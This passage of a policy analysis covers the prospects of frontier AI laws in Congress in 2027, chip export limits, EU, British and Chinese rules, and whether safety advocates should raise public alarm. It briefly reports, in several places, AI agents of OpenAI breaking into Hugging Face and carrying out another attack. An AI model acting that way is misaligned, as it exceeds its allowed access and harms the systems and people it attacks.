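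Every bill that has not become law dies when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors can introduce the same text the next day, but it must go through committee again. This hardly affects FRONTIER, which no committee has approved. Trahan sits on Energy and Commerce, which Democrats will control from January, so her bill should get a hearing more easily than under Republicans.

### What a major bill needs on the floor

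The same Congress did pass one big, contested bill after the election. The energy permitting bill, formally the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, runs to almost 500 pages and amends several of the country's main environmental laws. It went to Trump for his signature in early December.

Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) describes how long the permitting bill took. The senior Republicans and Democrats on two Senate committees negotiated throughout the two-year Congress and released a compromise on September 30. They changed it during the recess after other senators complained. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it, and members filed more than 170 further amendments. Two Oregon Democrats, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, then withheld their consent to a schedule for voting on amendments, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting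 overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 62 to 33 on November 19 without adopting any of the further amendments.

Ten days passed between those two Senate votes, even though almost three-quarters of senators had voted to go ahead. The majority leader has limited floor time each year, and nominations and spending bills take up much of it. A frontier AI bill would probably need at least ten days too, because it would be newer to most senators and would attract amendments on chatbots, copyright and jobs.

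The House can pass bills with broad support more quickly under suspension of the rules, which bars amendments but requires two-thirds of the votes cast. Speaker Mike Johnson considered this for the permitting bill, then chose the ordinary procedure, which requires only a simple majority. The bill passed by 249 to 176, and the same votes would have left it 35 short under suspension.

The frontier AI bills lack most of what helped the permitting bill, which Trump strongly supported and whose negotiators included the leaders of the committees in charge. Only the Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz effort has had similar backing, since Thune runs the Senate floor and Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee. But Gold's sources had expected that bill in September, and in December Hashim and colleagues did not count it among the serious frontier bills. Both men will lose control of the Senate's business in January,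 after which Thune will be able to help an AI bill mainly by bringing Republican votes.

### The votes in 2027

From January, Democrats will have at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. The table shows how many Republicans they would need at each step if every Democrat supported the bill and every member voted.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
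| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The House should be the easy part, because a Democratic Speaker will choose which bills reach the floor and a bill could still pass with up to 41 Democrats voting no.

Finding four Republican senators is difficult but realistic. Hawley has sponsored a bill to require testing, John Curtis and Todd Young said during the summer that some form of oversight or review might be needed, and Thune and Cruz have worked on a bill of their own. But these five want different things. Cruz favours narrow rules on catastrophic risk, while Hawley's bill would cover every developer above a computing threshold. A text that satisfied four of them could easily lose a few Democrats who thought it too weak,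 and each Democrat lost would have to be replaced by another Republican. Absences also make it harder, because the bill needs 60 votes no matter how many senators are present.

Overriding a veto would be far harder. Democrats would need a quarter of Senate Republicans and almost a fifth of House Republicans to vote against their own president. Only six House Republicans are named here as sponsors of a frontier bill (Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Erin Houchin, Moran, Maloy and Mike Lawler), and some of those bills are mild. Even if all six return in January, 25 more would have to join them. So any frontier law passed before 2029 will almost certainly need Trump's signature.

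AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that might hold back an industry he sees as vital to global competition and the stock market. His administration has already sought delayed releases and outside audits without a law, however, which leaves some room for agreement. But a statute would limit the president as well as the companies. He would have to act on published criteria and defend his decisions in court, and under FRONTIER he could no longer improvise. He may prefer to keep his informal power, even if he agrees with what a bill would do.

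Certain budget bills avoid the 60-vote rule and can pass the Senate by a simple majority, which is how House Republicans hoped to pass their ban on state AI laws in 2025. Senate rules limit these bills to measures that mainly change spending or revenue. Democrats could therefore use one to give CAISI a much larger budget, though Trump could still veto it. A licensing rule or an audit requirement would probably not qualify.

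### Why the lame-duck session is a poor time for AI rules

Congress is now in its lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the next Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu told Bloomberg Government that the Kill Switch Act was "a common sense idea" that could pass before the session ends.

Little time remains to pass the bill, which was still in committee in late November. A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If Congress adjourns for good before those days run out, he can kill the bill by not signing it, and Congress cannot override him. A bill that reached Trump after about December 22 would face that risk.

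Most Democrats also have a reason to wait. During the permitting debate, Casar urged colleagues to hold out for a better bill because they would soon control both chambers. Forty-six House Democrats voted for the permitting bill anyway, but the argument for waiting is stronger for AI. A deal made now would need Johnson's approval and would probably include more preemption, whereas in January Democrats can start from Trahan's floor or from SAFE. Lieu himself is drafting a broader bill on testing, auditing and disclosure for the new Congress.

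If Democrats wait, public attention may fade, as Downs would predict, or a single-party bill may stall in the Senate. Even so, few of them will accept a weak law in December when they expect to write a stronger one in the spring.

### Chip export limits may pass first

The first major AI restriction to pass Congress may apply to chips rather than models. Congress has passed a bill authorizing the military's programmes every year for more than six decades. Because members treat this defense bill as essential, sponsors try to attach measures that could not get floor time on their own. Supporters of preemption tried to attach it in 2025 and failed. This year lawmakers from both parties want to attach limits on the sale of advanced AI chips to China.

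Four proposals are prominent, and The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains what each would do:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to chip export rules. Lau and colleagues add that an updated version would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or renting it remote access to them.
- The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track where their advanced chips are and tell the government if they suspect that a banned user has them.
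- The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.
- The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate Chinese companies' use of rented chips in data centers abroad.

A scandal involving Nvidia created an opening for these bills. In late October, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive at Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang acknowledged an affair, resigned on November 12 and returned eleven days later, after Trump pressed the board to reinstate him. He has told Congress that he did not know she might be an asset or that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Records released by a House committee chair also showed that the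 Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped as of May.

The episode fits Kingdon's account. The Chip Security Act dates from May 2025, so a solution was ready when the problem drew attention. The politics are also favorable, because Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support putting chip limits in the defense bill. Johnson refused, by contrast, to rush a vote on frontier safety. Republicans who dislike regulating American developers can vote for chip limits aimed at China without changing their minds about regulation.

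The cost to industry has fallen as well. Nvidia said in August that its revenue from selling chips to Chinese data centers was near zero, so a ban on those sales would have little effect on its current earnings. After resisting limits for years, the company now says it is open to some. But it said in July that the remote access bill could have "a material impact on our business". By Wilson's reasoning, the sales ban should be easier to pass than the remote access rules, though anger at Nvidia could change that.

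Trump may still object, since his administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. But he would have to veto the whole defense bill to stop the chip limits. He vetoed one in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him. The limits are probably in greater danger from party leaders, who could drop them while negotiating the final text.

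Chip limits would not make any American model safer, but they could help frontier rules indirectly by weakening the argument that China will overtake the United States if American companies slow down. They could also let members of Congress tell voters that they had acted on AI. Passing them would be good evidence that Congress can restrict the AI industry when the target is a foreign rival, but not that it will accept audits or licences at home.

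### The fight over a select committee

A temporary select committee on AI is one possible solution to the problem of eight committees. It could bring together members interested in AI, hold hearings and, if the House agreed, issue subpoenas. Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule one out. According to Lau and colleagues, Semafor reported in November that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. These Democrats will gain the most power over AI bills in January, and a select committee would take away some of that power.

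The Senate has a similar disagreement. Chris Van Hollen, who challenged Chuck Schumer for the Democratic leadership, had backed a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer won on December 1 and has not said whether he supports the idea. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own six principles for frontier AI in October, in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). She is in line to chair that committee and has little reason to hand the subject to a new one.

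A select committee's value would depend on its powers. Many can only investigate and recommend, so their bills still go to the standing committees. In 2002, however, the House created one to combine the standing committees' recommendations into a single bill establishing the Department of Homeland Security. An AI committee with that role could recombine the parts of the Great American AI Act. One that only investigated could still force companies to disclose incidents, but it might also let the House appear to be acting on AI while Energy and Commerce decided what would pass.

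The chairs who oppose a new committee have a reasonable argument as well as a selfish one. The committee would need members, staff and rules, which take months to arrange, whereas Energy and Commerce can hold a hearing on Trahan's bill in January. If Jeffries wants a law in 2027, the quickest course may be to give one existing committee the lead and set deadlines for the others.

The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus offers some coordination but has no formal power. Its three co-chairs, Whitesides, Beyer and Moran, each back a different frontier bill. They could agree on a common text before any committee has to give something up.

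### Eighteen months is a long time in AI

A serious problem with SAFE is that most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it became law, which Hashim and colleagues call a "very, very long wait". The Commerce secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

If Congress had passed SAFE in early June 2025, its main provisions would only now be taking effect. Since then, Anthropic has built Mythos, the Commerce Department has taken two models offline, and OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. The law would have covered none of this, apart from whatever the secretary chose to stop in an emergency. If Dario Amodei's September warning about the next 6 to 12 months is even roughly right, SAFE's evaluators would start work after the danger they are meant to catch had already arrived.

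The political calendar makes the delay worse. If Trump signed SAFE in July 2027, which would be quick, most of it would take effect in January 2029, as his successor took office. A hostile successor could leave the evaluators' jobs unfilled. Companies would also have a year and a half to lobby for changes. Colorado's 2024 AI law also had a delayed start, and legislators weakened it before it took effect. But Trump might find it easier to sign a law that mostly binds the next president.

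Some delay is unavoidable. On its current budget, CAISI cannot place skilled staff inside every frontier company by next spring. Federal agencies normally have to publish proposed rules and consider comments before making them final. The Kill Switch Act allows 90 days for its rules and the July FRONTIER bill allows 180 days for its main ones, but neither deadline ensures that qualified inspectors will be available. Brad Carson, president of ARI, said FRONTIER's market of private auditors would take years to set up.

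The better criticism of SAFE is that it delays too many duties by the same amount. Large developers already publish safety plans and report some incidents under state law, so federal versions of those duties could start within weeks. Binding standards, embedded evaluators and limits on capability growth need more preparation. Starting the reports early would also make the emergency power more useful. Without them, the secretary could halt any dangerous model during the law's first 18 months but would depend largely on companies, leaks and voluntary tests to identify one.

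## Why Europe, Britain and China moved at different times

The timing of AI rules suggests that AI advances do not open policy windows by themselves. Every government learned about ChatGPT at about the same time, in the last weeks of 2022, but they did not act at the same time. China had binding rules for chatbots in force by August 2023, and the European Union agreed on duties for general-purpose models that December. Britain's government promised a law on frontier AI in 2024 but, like the US Congress, still has not passed one.

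### A European bill already in progress

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI by what people use it for. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. A chatbot with a very wide range of uses did not fit this scheme. Some governments had noticed the gap in 2022, but ChatGPT made it urgent. The European Parliament added duties for general-purpose models in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final text in December.

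The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* explains that developers of such models must assess and reduce risks, keep the models secure and promptly report serious incidents. CSIS found that the EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. But Illinois is stricter on audits, because the Act itself does not require outside evaluations.

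ChatGPT therefore changed the contents of a bill that already had sponsors and a timetable. The Act took about three years from proposal to law. If the Commission had started from nothing in early 2023 and moved at the same speed, it would have finished in 2026, by which time it was trying to loosen its AI rules.

The bill also faced a serious risk of defeat in the Council, where member governments vote. Four governments can block a law if they represent more than 35 percent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy, which opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, together have about 47 percent, so they needed only one ally. They accepted lighter duties instead, probably in part because a fight over one chapter could have defeated an Act they otherwise wanted. In Congress, by contrast, Obernolte and Trahan had to separate their frontier rules from the popular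 parts of their draft.

### What the Omnibus loosened

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

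One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. The other was economic. In 2025 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank who had written an influential report on Europe's weak competitiveness, called for a pause on the high-risk rules. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) describes the Omnibus as a response to growing geopolitical competition.

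OpenAI disclosed its breach of Hugging Face six days before the Omnibus took effect, too late to influence the text, which legislators had already settled. The delay did not affect the main duties on frontier developers, because those had applied since August 2025. Europe eased its rules for ordinary businesses that use AI more than its rules for the companies that build the most capable models.

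The Omnibus also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, with effect from December 2, 2026. In Le and colleagues' scheme, such a ban is popular and costs industry little, while the postponed duties are expensive and few voters have heard of them. So one law could loosen some rules while tightening others without much contradiction.

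### What European experts expected

In mid-2024, Ojanen and colleagues asked experts which AI policies they wanted and which they expected. They used a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey that maps disagreement among experts instead of pushing them toward consensus. They invited 203 people from EU institutions, universities, think tanks and industry. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, 29 different people in all.

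In the first round, respondents rated how likely it was that safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models "in the next few years". Ten of the 22 called this unlikely or very unlikely, nine were neutral and two thought it likely. Yet 48 percent considered such restrictions desirable, and only 24 percent undesirable. The gap between what respondents wanted and what they expected was wider for strong global governance of AI by 2030, which 86 percent wanted and 28 percent expected.

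The group was small and self-selected, with only two people from industry in the first round. The researchers let new people join in the second round and did not ask anyone to revise earlier answers, so the results are a snapshot of opinion rather than a refined forecast. But a panel this friendly to regulation might have been expected to overrate regulation's chances. So far the experts' doubts have held up, because the EU has not severely restricted large models. They were also right to worry about implementation. When asked what would keep the Act up to date, 84 percent of them rated enough money and staff for enforcement as important, a larger share than for any feature of the law's text.

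### Britain's missing bill

Labour won the 2024 election. In its first King's Speech that July, which set out the government's planned laws, it promised to seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026), a draft was due by the end of 2024 and a consultation in late 2025, but neither had appeared by March 2026.

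The British government had planned a short bill that would make companies submit models to the AI Security Institute for testing, and it had few opponents. According to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian report from June 2025, ministers delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. They then planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which added many opponents because ministers were already fighting musicians and the House of Lords over the issue.

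Public opinion was no obstacle. Mediafax cites a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes in which 88 percent of Britons wanted the government to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed serious risks. The question did not mention any downside, a weakness it shares with the most lopsided American polls. Still, Labour had a large majority, a written promise and public support, so by the usual count of veto points the bill should have been easy to pass.

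Ministers say the problem is that Britain has few companies to regulate. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner, and the other leading developers are American or Chinese. On December 6, 2026, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law requiring developers to allow independent testing, a day after the head of the intelligence service MI6 said they must allow it. He warned in Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed such a law, and that having "no one to regulate" was as bad as having no regulation.

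The best available figures only modestly support this fear. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of regulation, cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of model releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain, compared with the United States. Britain has no frontier law, so something else must explain its 7 percent, and the EU still got most models on time. But Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so a company might be more willing to leave it.

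Concern about Britain's dependence on Washington is better founded. The Trump administration temporarily stopped testers outside the United States from examining new American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The British institute had resumed testing by October, but only because Washington allowed it.

### The campaign in Parliament

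ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, began briefing British legislators in late 2024. It asks them to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. By May 5, 2026, 125 had signed, 93 of them from Westminster and the rest from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* About three staff did the briefing, and nearly half the previously uncommitted politicians they met agreed to sign. The post's writers disclose a conflict of interest, since they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

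The Westminster signatures were split almost evenly between the two chambers, so about 7 percent of the House of Commons had signed. lgonza compares this with Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" campaign for a climate law, which won the support of 412 members, or 64 percent. A climate bill appeared in the government's programme 18 months after that campaign began. A parliamentary motion on climate was easier to sign than a statement about extinction, but the difference in support is large.

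Most of ControlAI's supporters also don't decide what becomes law. British ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable, and companies concentrate on them. lgonza counted 314 AI-related ministerial meetings at the technology department alone between late 2024 and the end of 2025, with almost nine industry voices for every non-industry voice. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting across the whole government.

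The campaign has been better at producing proposals. In March 2026 Labour MP Alex Sobel put forward an amendment, written with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP, leads the campaign in the Lords. Lord Clement-Jones, whom ControlAI lists as a supporter, proposed a similar "kill switch" in the Lords. The government rejected it, arguing that Britain can't "simply turn AI off" when others can build or misuse a model elsewhere.

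In September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes its contents). It was due for a second reading on November 13. But bills from individual members rarely become law, and according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, this one was unlikely to get much further without government backing.

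### A new prime minister changes his mind

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* That changed in November, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions took services offline. Burnham said the attack's speed suggested that AI tools had helped. When senior MPs questioned him on November 30, he also cited a warning letter from the AI Security Institute and conversations with AI companies, some of which had told him that intervention was needed (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

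A domestic law was the obvious next step. Twelve days earlier, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had pointed out that the institute cannot insist on seeing a model before release. The committee wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session and a separate regulator that could pause risky training or prohibit a release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

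Burnham chose diplomacy instead. His plan, published in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is for human control, prompt incident reports, independent checks on developers and protection against misuse. He wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree to these in a "Manchester Compact". The announcement includes a cabinet committee and money for testing, but no bill on frontier AI, even though his party has a majority in parliament. The G20 works by consensus, so any large member, including the United States or China, can refuse to agree.

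The British government has acted faster where it already had a bill. On October 19, ninety days after OpenAI's disclosure, it added an AI clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the Lords (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Accounts of the clause's scope differ. Smith thinks it would let ministers inspect and penalise AI developers anywhere in the world if essential services rely on their models. Miller, who works for a company that monitors AI agents, describes it in *Cyber security* as a power to gather information after someone loses control of an agent. Miller's version is closer to the government's description, but ministers will set the details later through secondary legislation. The bill had not become law by the start of December.

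### China's rules and the party's priorities

China issued its rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, images and video, on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It already had rules for recommendation algorithms. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI, and the final Interim Measures took effect on August 15. Companies whose public chatbots could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

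In practice, a Chinese company needs the state's agreement before it offers a chatbot to the public, which is the closest thing to licensing in any of these countries. But the assessments focus on forbidden political content, discrimination and personal data rather than on whether a model could escape control or help build a weapon. The measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not cover a model like the one that broke into Hugging Face until its release.

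Kingdon's politics stream works differently in China, because the Communist Party's leaders decide which interests count and no opposition party can win office by promising stricter rules. A policy window opens there when a problem affects something the leadership already cares about, such as control of information or rivalry with the United States. Officials can then act within months, but nobody outside the party can make a window open.

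Economic interests still shape the result. The April 2023 draft would have made providers guarantee that their training data were true and accurate. The final measures, which economic and science ministries also signed, required only effective steps to improve the data. Chinese companies were trying to catch up with OpenAI at the time, and officials evidently did not want to stop them. The State Council planned an AI law in 2023, but had dropped it from its legislative plan by 2025.

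The export controls that China's commerce ministry proposed on October 16, 2026 show how the leadership's priorities set the agenda. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies and would restrict the deployment of some models overseas, though not foreigners' access through websites or apps. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, but the rules control who gets the technology, not how safely companies build it. Exporters must already register the listed technologies in advance, although the list is not final, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, whereas an American bill at the same stage would not bind anyone.

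### Which differences mattered most

| | EU | Britain | China | US Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant rules under way when ChatGPT appeared | AI Act, proposed in 2021 | None | Rules on algorithms and synthetic media | None close to passing |
| Leading developers at home | Few, mainly Mistral | None under British ownership | Several | Most of them |
| Who can stop a rule | Commission, Parliament or a group of governments | In practice, ministers | Party leaders | Committees, 41 senators or the president |
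| First binding duties on general-purpose models | Agreed in 2023, applied from 2025 | None | 2023 | None |

The number of veto points explains the least about the timing. Britain has far fewer than the EU but has no frontier AI law. A government with few veto points can move quickly once it wants to, as China did, but a few ministers can also shelve a promise without a vote.

Public opinion does not explain the differences either. Support for a pause was about the same in all six countries that Public First polled in September.

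Timing depended mostly on whether a government already had a law in progress. The EU and China both adapted existing work in response to ChatGPT, while Britain and the United States would have had to start from nothing. Four cases are too few to prove this, and the EU also regulates technology more readily than the others. Britain provides better evidence because Labour has governed since July 2024. It has not produced the promised frontier bill under either of its prime ministers, but Burnham's ministers added an AI clause to the cyber bill within three months of OpenAI's disclosure.

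Economic worry best explains the retreats, including the Omnibus, Britain's delay and China's softer final text. Domestic AI companies matter mostly because they give governments something specific to worry about. France wanted to protect Mistral, while Britain, which had no such company, feared losing access to models built elsewhere. Governments can therefore find a reason to hesitate whether or not they have an AI industry.

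## Whether advocates should seek public alarm or work quietly

People who campaign for AI safety rules can choose how loudly to talk about the danger, though not when an incident happens or who wins an election. Some want to tell the public plainly that AI could kill everyone, and expect politicians to accept stricter rules once enough voters are worried. Others want to settle the rules with a few officials and companies before most voters take an interest. Both groups want governments to regulate frontier AI, but they disagree about how public attention affects legislation.

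### The case for speaking bluntly

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In MIRI's mid-2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he accuses many advocates of cowardice for hiding what they believe, though he doesn't object to politeness. He recalls a dinner at which the boldest thing other guests would tell an elected official was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start within three years.

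Soares also cites early reactions to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised it in private would not do so in public. These reactions are evidence that some politicians will listen to a blunt warning, but not that they will take a political risk because of it.

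Soares advised the drafters of SB 1047 to say openly that AI threatens extinction and to write rules to match. After Newsom's veto, one of them concluded that the bill should have been milder. Soares thought it had sounded like red tape for an ordinary industry, because nobody who expected extinction would ask for annual reports. He admits that the veto fits both explanations. He also understates how much the bill demanded, since it required outside audits and a shutdown capability. A stricter version would have given companies more to attack, and it is hard to name anyone it would have won over.

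In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, draws on two years of meetings with European and international officials to argue that good proposals already exist, but most of the people who could adopt them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. By mid-2026, about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, but only about three were pushing for safety at some personal sacrifice. The post says advocates should mainly target the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers and their advisers, who need to hear the same warning repeatedly from independent people because one meeting rarely changes a mind.

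The post's author admits to having a stake in the argument, since CeSIA does this kind of work. The post also reports that only one of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI used the word "takeover". This is one of its most striking figures, but it is weaker than it looks because about 7 percent of the submissions raised loss of control in some form.

Other campaigners want a mass movement. They point out that companies fought SB 1047 even though it was fairly moderate, so moderation gained nothing. They also argue that if a pause became a serious possibility, audits would start to look like the compromise. Some supporters of public pressure, however, would not begin with extinction. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues against doing so and also asks whether intermittent pressure lasts long enough to produce broad safeguards.

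### The case for staying out of the limelight

Leicht gives the fullest reply in his April 2026 essay *Seductive Salience*. He thinks that once voters care strongly about some aspect of AI, policy on it starts to depend on things that have little to do with AI. He expects people to blame AI if unemployment rises for any reason, and politicians to fit AI into fights they are already having, as Bernie Sanders does with corporations and Josh Hawley with big technology firms. A bill's chances may then depend more on inflation than on whether it would work.

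Leicht accepts that some policies need public pressure, since Congress will not quietly redistribute large sums to workers who lose their jobs to AI. But he thinks that frontier safety rules need precision and that a slightly wrong rule can be worse than none. For example, strict conditions on releasing a model to the public might lead a company to use its best models only internally, where outsiders can see less of what the models do. He even suggests that advocates and companies spend their political money on persuading politicians to talk about something else for a while.

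This plan keeps the public out of the decision for a time, which Leicht says troubles him. He answers that elected representatives may try to work out a solution and let voters judge it afterwards. That would be more reassuring if industry and civil society had equal access during the quiet period. According to figures in the CeSIA post, 84 of the European Commission's 97 senior meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry and 12 with civil society. Leicht concedes that if companies refuse every compromise, advocates have good reason to turn to the public.

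Advocates can be blunt without going public, though. They can tell a minister in private that AI may kill everyone, which is roughly what the head of CeSIA recommends. Leicht objects mainly to publicity.

### Preparing before a crisis

gabsherm starts from the hypothesis that advocates would have more influence in a crisis if they prepared for it further in advance. The 2008 bank rescue grew out of a three-page Treasury proposal written months before the collapse. In 2020 a government commission published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity, nine months before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, a major breach of American government systems. Congress drew heavily on them for a 2022 law on reporting such attacks.

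AI advocates would therefore need short draft proposals, a clear account of the problem and, above all, congressional staff who already trust them. Trust is the hardest to get, since in all these cases the proposals came from people inside government or close to it. Congress might not consider an equally good draft from an outside group.

Advocates on both sides accept most of this advice. Leicht wants advocates to work out policies before the public demands action, and the CeSIA post recommends that they record their predictions publicly, so that they gain credibility when events prove them right. Its author admits that CeSIA was too slow when Anthropic announced Mythos. In July, the members of Congress who responded to OpenAI's disclosure within days already had drafts, which also fits the advice.

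### What alarm has produced

Public anger has worked best at stopping proposals. The coalition that defeated the 2025 ban on state AI laws ranged, in Leicht's words, from "artists in Nashville to doomers on War Room", the podcast of former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. Its members only had to agree to oppose the ban. But the fight also made careful bargaining harder. In Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026), Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute, a think tank, says critics now call even narrow preemption proposals "a gift to big tech" before anyone has seriously discussed what the proposals would do.

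September 2026 was the first real test of whether alarm could help pass legislation. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, describes an ordinary meeting in suburban New Jersey where his neighbours asked their congresswoman about self-improving machines taking over the world. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun says that fear of rogue agents had merged with existing anger about data centers. She adds that technocratic safety advocates had long hesitated to work with Sanders or the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson. By September, Soares had appeared on Carlson's show.

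It is hard to say how much the blunt warnings contributed. Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, lists other incidents that became public within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation, including an attempt to make biological weapons with Anthropic's models and another attack by OpenAI's agents. People had heard warnings of extinction for years without reacting like this, so the incidents probably mattered more than the warnings.

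The bills that followed only partly support Leicht's fear of crude rules. The Sanders–Casar ban defines superintelligence so loosely that it might cover products now on sale. But the SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before companies use them internally, which addresses Leicht's worry about driving dangerous work out of sight. Its sponsors wrote a careful bill despite the alarm, though none of these bills has yet gone through the bargaining in which Leicht expects bills to lose their precision.

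House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican with the power to block a bill, also softened his tone. He ruled out quick legislation in mid-September, but after companies signed the White House accord at the end of the month, he said that "a little oversight", meaning transparency and outside audits, would be appropriate (quoted by thezvi in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*). That committed him to little, since the companies had just accepted audits voluntarily.

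The quiet approach has not reliably produced precise rules either. A few officials wrote the White House's testing order in response to Mythos, with little public involvement. Yet in ChinaTalk's summer 2026 interview *how ai becomes a political crisis*, Leicht himself says the resulting system focuses far too much on hacking. Defenders who get early access to a hacking model can fix their software before the model's release. Early access to a model that designs pathogens helps much less, because nobody can stockpile vaccines against every disease it might produce. Leicht blames officials who had prepared nothing and overreacted to the first danger they noticed.

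Anthropic also tried to work quietly, showing lawmakers a draft bill that thezvi's *AI #191* describes as similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. Dario Amodei published much stricter principles only after the draft had leaked. Events other than the leak may have changed his mind, but few people outside the company could object to the bill's terms while the talks were private.

### Whether a modest law leads to a stronger one

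Soares thinks weak laws do harm because they make annual paperwork look like a sensible answer to a threat of extinction. Defenders of modest laws reply that legislators learn from them and can strengthen them later. CSIS describes the states as laboratories for testing laws in this way.

The state record mostly favours the defenders. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and a year later the governor's expert panel recommended compulsory testing and a shutdown power. Illinois started from California's model and added the audits that California had dropped. Legislators in neither state treated the first law as final. The incidents of 2026 may have pushed California further than it would otherwise have gone, but its existing law did not stop it from going further.

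A weak federal law would be more dangerous if it set a ceiling, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act did, because states could not pass stricter rules. A modest federal law that set a floor would carry much less of this risk, though politicians could still use it to claim that they had solved the problem.

### Which approach makes AI partisan

Leicht fears that a mass movement will tie AI safety to one party, but quiet work had much the same effect in 2023. Advocates worked with Biden's officials on measures that needed no votes in Congress. Republicans were seldom asked to support the work publicly, and many came to see AI safety as a Democratic project.

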